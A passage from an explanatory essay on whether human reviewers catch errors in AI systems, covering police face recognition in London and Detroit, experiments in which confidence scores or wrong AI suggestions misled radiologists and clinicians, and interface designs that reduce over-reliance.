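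London's Metropolitan Police publish something closer to that. Their cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, using a high threshold for a match, and an officer looks at the person before acting. In the year to September 2025, the cameras scanned more than three million faces and gave about 2,000 alerts, which led to 962 arrests. Ten of the alerts were false. Eight of those ten people were Black, which is worrying even in so small a sample, though the proportion partly depends on where the police put the cameras.

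The London system has two advantages over a Detroit-style search. It can return no match, and usually does, and the officer can compare the watchlist photograph with the actual person and ask them questions. The police figures don't include wanted people who walked past unrecognised, so they provide little evidence of how often the system misses someone.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Treating the software's matches as leads is a safeguard only if people notice when the software is wrong. Experiments on whether they do are mostly discouraging. In 2015 White and colleagues showed people a target face and eight candidates from a real passport system. On adult faces, students were wrong more than half the time, and so were passport officers who did this task as part of their job. Specialist examiners with long training did about 20 percentage points better, which supports employing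 specialists rather than relying on experience alone.

Showing reviewers a confidence score beside each face can make their judgements worse. In an experiment published in 2025, 149 volunteers compared a picture of a culprit with three candidates that face recognition had supposedly found. The researchers randomly gave each candidate a high, medium or low confidence score. People tended to think the candidate with the high score looked most like the culprit, and wrongly identified that candidate most often. Because the scores changed how similar the faces seemed, asking reviewers to "use their own judgement" would not have undone the effect.

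Radiologists can also be misled by wrong suggestions they believe come from an AI. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced group chose the right category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%.

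People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. Agarwal and colleagues gave 180 radiologists the predictions of an AI that was more accurate than most of them, but the radiologists' diagnoses did not improve on average. They gave the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own, and treated the two as independent even though both came from the same X-ray.

These two mistakes determine whether review helps at all. If the AI is right with probability a, the reviewer keeps a share k of its correct answers and fixes a share c of its wrong ones, then

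accuracy with review = ak + (1 − a)c.

If an AI is right 95% of the time and a reviewer fixes half of its errors, review raises accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. But if the reviewer also overrules more than 2.6% of the AI's correct answers, review lowers accuracy overall. As the AI improves, fewer mistaken reversals are enough to cancel the benefit. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average somewhat worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (a standardised difference of −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This is a reason not to add a reviewer purely for accuracy, but it may not apply to arrests, where the reviewer can bring in evidence that the software never had.

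Explanations have done little to help. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested 457 American clinicians on cases of acute breathing failure. Without AI, their accuracy was 73%. A good AI model raised it by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 points with a heat map marking the parts of the X-ray behind the model's prediction. A deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone over 80, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. That difference was small enough to be chance, even though the maps often highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease.

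General training hasn't stopped people from following faulty AI advice either. In a 2025 randomised trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with advice from a chatbot. All had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to check its answers. Doctors whose advice had errors planted in half the cases scored 73%, against 85% for those whose advice had none. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, and a chatbot's fluent reasoning may be more persuasive than a system's numerical score. But few police officers get close to 20 hours of training. Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions relies on similar vigilance, since a physician has to spot a rare bad prescription after a long run of good ones.

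Having people decide before they see the AI's answer looks more promising. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the interface slowed them down, for instance by making them commit to an answer first, than when it only added an explanation. They also liked the slower interfaces less, which may be why few products work that way. A police force could do the same by having an examiner compare the faces without seeing scores or rankings, and record a judgement before learning which candidate the software ranked highest.

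Detroit has changed both the warning its officers read and the rules they follow. Under the 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit, its police may not arrest anyone based on a face recognition result alone, or on a result followed only by a photo line-up. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before they can hold the line-up.
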